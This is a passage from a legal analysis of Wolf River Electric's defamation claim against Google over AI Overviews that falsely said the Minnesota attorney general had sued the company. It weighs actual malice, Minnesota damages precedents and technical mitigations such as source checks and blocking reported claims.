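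Courts have started to take this kind of evidence seriously. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling in which the judge gave weight to Starbuck's earlier letters to Google's lawyers. If Wolf River sent a similar letter in 2024, it could use the same argument.

A business's complaint doesn't prove that an accusation is false, and if Google had to remove every accusation that a business disputed, dishonest companies would benefit the most. Avolta, which the attorney general did sue, would also have liked Google to stop telling customers about the lawsuit. But Google could check whether the attorney general had sued Wolf River by reading the pages it had cited and then looking at his announcements and the court records. A dispute over whether an installer damaged someone's roof would be much harder for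 Google to resolve.

Another objection is that an unsuccessful repair isn't malice. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that recklessness requires serious doubts about a statement's truth. After March 2025, people at Google could hardly have believed the claim about Wolf River, but they might honestly have believed that their software no longer produced it. If so, the November overview would be evidence of poor testing, and so of negligence, but weak evidence of actual malice. This defense would be less convincing if Google's engineers had tested only the exact searches in the complaint.

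This assumes that Section 230 doesn't apply. If it does, a warning may make no difference, because courts have protected search engines under it even when the search engines left results up after a complaint.

### Why the claim could return after a fix

The owner of a false web page can delete it, but an overview has no permanent page to delete, because Google's software can write new text for each search. Even if Google removed all six overviews in the complaint, its software could still write a similar one when somebody searched in slightly different words.

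In one example from the amended complaint, a search about one of the company's officers produced an overview that began with the real case against Brio Energy, then added that Wolf River "was also a target of the lawsuit" and that Justin Nielsen was named in it. The November overview advised customers to complain to the attorney general's office "as they are already involved with the company." A filter that matched only the phrase "sued by the attorney general" would miss both statements.

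James Keene describes the same problem in his Illinois case. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that the life-sentence claim from May 2025 appeared again on June 15, 2026, this time with Butner, North Carolina, given as the location. By then his lawsuit had been in federal court for almost nine months.

A late correction also doesn't reach people who have already read the claim. In his complaint, quoted by Reason, the Utah man suing over false sex-crime accusations says many people wouldn't believe his explanation because of what they had seen on Google.

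### Requiring a source that accuses the company

Google could allow an overview to repeat an accusation against a company only if a cited page names the company beside the accusation. How well this rule worked would depend a lot on how strictly the software applied it.

The first summary in the complaint is a good test of checking claims against cited pages, because Wolf River Electric lists the pages cited for each part of it. If software checked only whether a cited page included both the company's name and the accusation, the false claim could pass, because the newspaper article names Wolf River and reports that the attorney general sued solar lenders. Checking whether the words appear near each other might also miss the error, because the article mentions Wolf River in its account of a man who gave the attorney general an affidavit. The software would have to check whether the page states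 that the attorney general sued Wolf River.

| Part of the summary | Cited pages that name Wolf River | Support for the accusation against Wolf River | Result of a strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney general is suing the company | Newspaper article, Angie's List review | None | Remove |
| Salespeople said electricity bills would end | Newspaper article | None | Remove |
| The company used high-pressure tactics | Newspaper article, Angie's List review, BBB review | One man called a sales pitch "predatory" | Keep as one man's opinion |
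| Customers weren't told about financing fees | Newspaper article | One man learned of a fee when he questioned the price | Keep, with that detail |
| Panels malfunctioned or had bad grid connections | Angie's List review, BBB review | A reviewer complained of roof damage, a different problem | Replace with the roof complaint |

The corrected overview would still tell customers about an expensive sales pitch and a damaged roof, but not about a lawsuit that never happened. Wolf River would probably lose some business because of it but would have little basis for a defamation claim.

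No one seems to have published a test of this rule on searches about small businesses, so its error rate is unknown. The rule would also hide some true information. Wolf River's legal name is LTL LED, LLC, so a strict check might reject a court record that used only that name. The problem is more serious with companies that change their names to escape a bad reputation. A homeowner searching for Avolta would want to know about complaints against Brio, and a simple name check could hide them.

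The rule wouldn't stop every false accusation either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes suits against Google and X by Sergii Grybniak, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of fraud and of selling unregistered crypto tokens. A federal court ruled against him over the registration but left the fraud charges undecided, and he settled without admitting to them. He says the AI products nevertheless reported that a court had found he committed fraud. The source documents name him beside the word "fraud", so a name check would pass, even though they don't say a court found him liable for it.

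In *Battle v. Microsoft*, another case that The Volokh Conspiracy mentions, the plaintiff says that an AI system merged documents about two people with similar names. Checking for the name would not prevent such an error.

The rule also works less well once a false claim has spread. An overview citing the Reddit comment about Wolf River would pass even the strict check, so Google would also need to consider whether an anonymous comment is a good enough source for an accusation of fraud.

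### Showing no overview

A more cautious option would be to show the ordinary links but no overview when someone searches for alleged wrongdoing by a business. This would prevent false overviews on those pages, and Google already withholds overviews in some other situations.

The searches are hard to recognize. A rule for the word "lawsuit" would have missed the November search, which used "complaint". It would also have missed searches for the name of Justin Nielsen, a Wolf River Electric officer. The company says Google told people who made those searches that the attorney general had sued him. Google would do better to check each drafted answer and withhold any that accuses a named business or person of breaking the law without a reliable source.

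People would lose some accurate warnings. A homeowner asking about GoodLeap might have to read several press releases to learn about the state's case. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often the overviews are wrong.

Suppose Google shows 10,000 overviews a month for searches like this, and 100 of them contain a false accusation. Suppose one in 16 people who see a false accusation abandons a purchase that would have earned the business $8,000. The expected harm is $500 for each false overview, or $50,000 a month. To make up for it, the other 9,900 overviews would have to be worth about $5 each to their readers, which seems like a lot for saving someone a few clicks. But if one overview in 10,000 were false, the accurate ones would need to be worth only about five cents each.

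These numbers are invented, and the real error rate could fall inside or outside this range. Google is much better able than Wolf River to measure it, and a jury might reasonably want to know whether Google did.

### Blocking a reported claim in any wording

Google could instead keep a list of claims it has confirmed to be false and compare each new draft with the list before showing it. The entry for Wolf River would be something like "the Minnesota attorney general has sued this company". Software would look for sentences with that meaning, including ones about a "target of the lawsuit" or an office that is "already involved".

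The evidence that this works is limited. In the Munich case, Google's system produced a more accurate overview after the publishers complained. Keene's allegations suggest it doesn't work, but it isn't publicly known whether Google tried to block the claims about him by their meaning or did very little.

A cruder version blocks a person's name completely. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped answering when it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. A block like this prevents the false claim, but it also hides everything true about the person and anyone else with the same name. It would be a bad solution for Wolf River because the company wants customers to find it.

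Blocking by meaning would hide much less, but a poor filter might still block accurate reports of the false claim, such as "Wolf River sued Google for saying that the attorney general had sued it", and leave customers without the correction. The entry would also need regular review, since the attorney general could later sue Wolf River, and customers would then need to know.

The list would help stop a false overview from returning, but only after a business complains. It would work best alongside a check on sources, which might prevent the first false overview.

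### What Minnesota law requires

In *Jadwin*, the promoter of a bond fund and his companies sued a Minneapolis newspaper. Minnesota's supreme court held that the promoter, as a private individual, could rely on negligence, meaning that the newspaper would have known its statements were false if it had taken reasonable care. But his companies had to prove actual malice, because the articles were about a matter of legitimate public interest.

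If a court applied this rule to Google, Wolf River's four officers would need to prove only negligence, while the company would need to prove actual malice. That would be awkward for the plaintiffs, because the company lost the sales. Negligence should be enough for the company too if it persuades the court that Google isn't a media defendant or that the public had no particular interest in the company's sales practices.

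In addition to the $24.7 million, Wolf River claimed "presumed general damages without requiring proof of specific financial harm" in the letter it sent with the complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy quoted.

In *Maethner v. Someplace Safe* (2019), Minnesota's supreme court ruled that a private plaintiff can't recover presumed damages for a statement about a matter of public concern without proving actual malice. A man had sued his former wife and a domestic violence charity, saying they had falsely portrayed him as an abuser. Neither defendant was a newspaper, so Google could probably rely on the decision even if it isn't a media company.

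The amended complaint adds an assertion that the false statements "are not a matter of public concern." Minnesota courts decide this from a statement's content, form and context. In *Johnson v. Freborg* (2023), the state's supreme court found that a woman's Facebook post accusing dance instructors of sexual assault involved a matter of public concern, even though it named particular people.

Wolf River's best precedent may be *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting company wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A student working for the company had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the contractor's. The US Supreme Court let the contractor keep its presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice, because the report concerned a private matter.

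The mistake was very similar to Google's, since both companies attributed someone else's legal trouble to a contractor. But the credit company sent its report confidentially to a few subscribers, while Google would show an overview to anyone who searched. The overviews also described a state consumer protection lawsuit, a subject that newspapers and the attorney general had been publicizing for years. A Minnesota court would therefore probably find that the overviews concerned a public matter.

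If Wolf River couldn't prove actual malice, it would have to prove its losses. It could still recover damages for lost profits and other harm to its reputation, but a jury couldn't simply assume that losses beyond those from four customers added up to $24.7 million. Punitive damages would be even harder to get. Minnesota allows them only with clear and convincing evidence that a defendant deliberately disregarded the rights or safety of others, which probably explains why Wolf River accuses Google of "deliberate disregard" in its complaint.

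The timing is a serious problem for Wolf River. Its last documented cancellation came on March 11, 2025, three days before Google received the lawsuit, and the $24.7 million is entirely for losses in 2024. What Google knew after March 14 can't show that it acted with actual malice before then. The best evidence of actual malice in that earlier period might be whatever Wolf River's executives typed into Google's correction tools, if they explained the mistake clearly and someone at Google read it.
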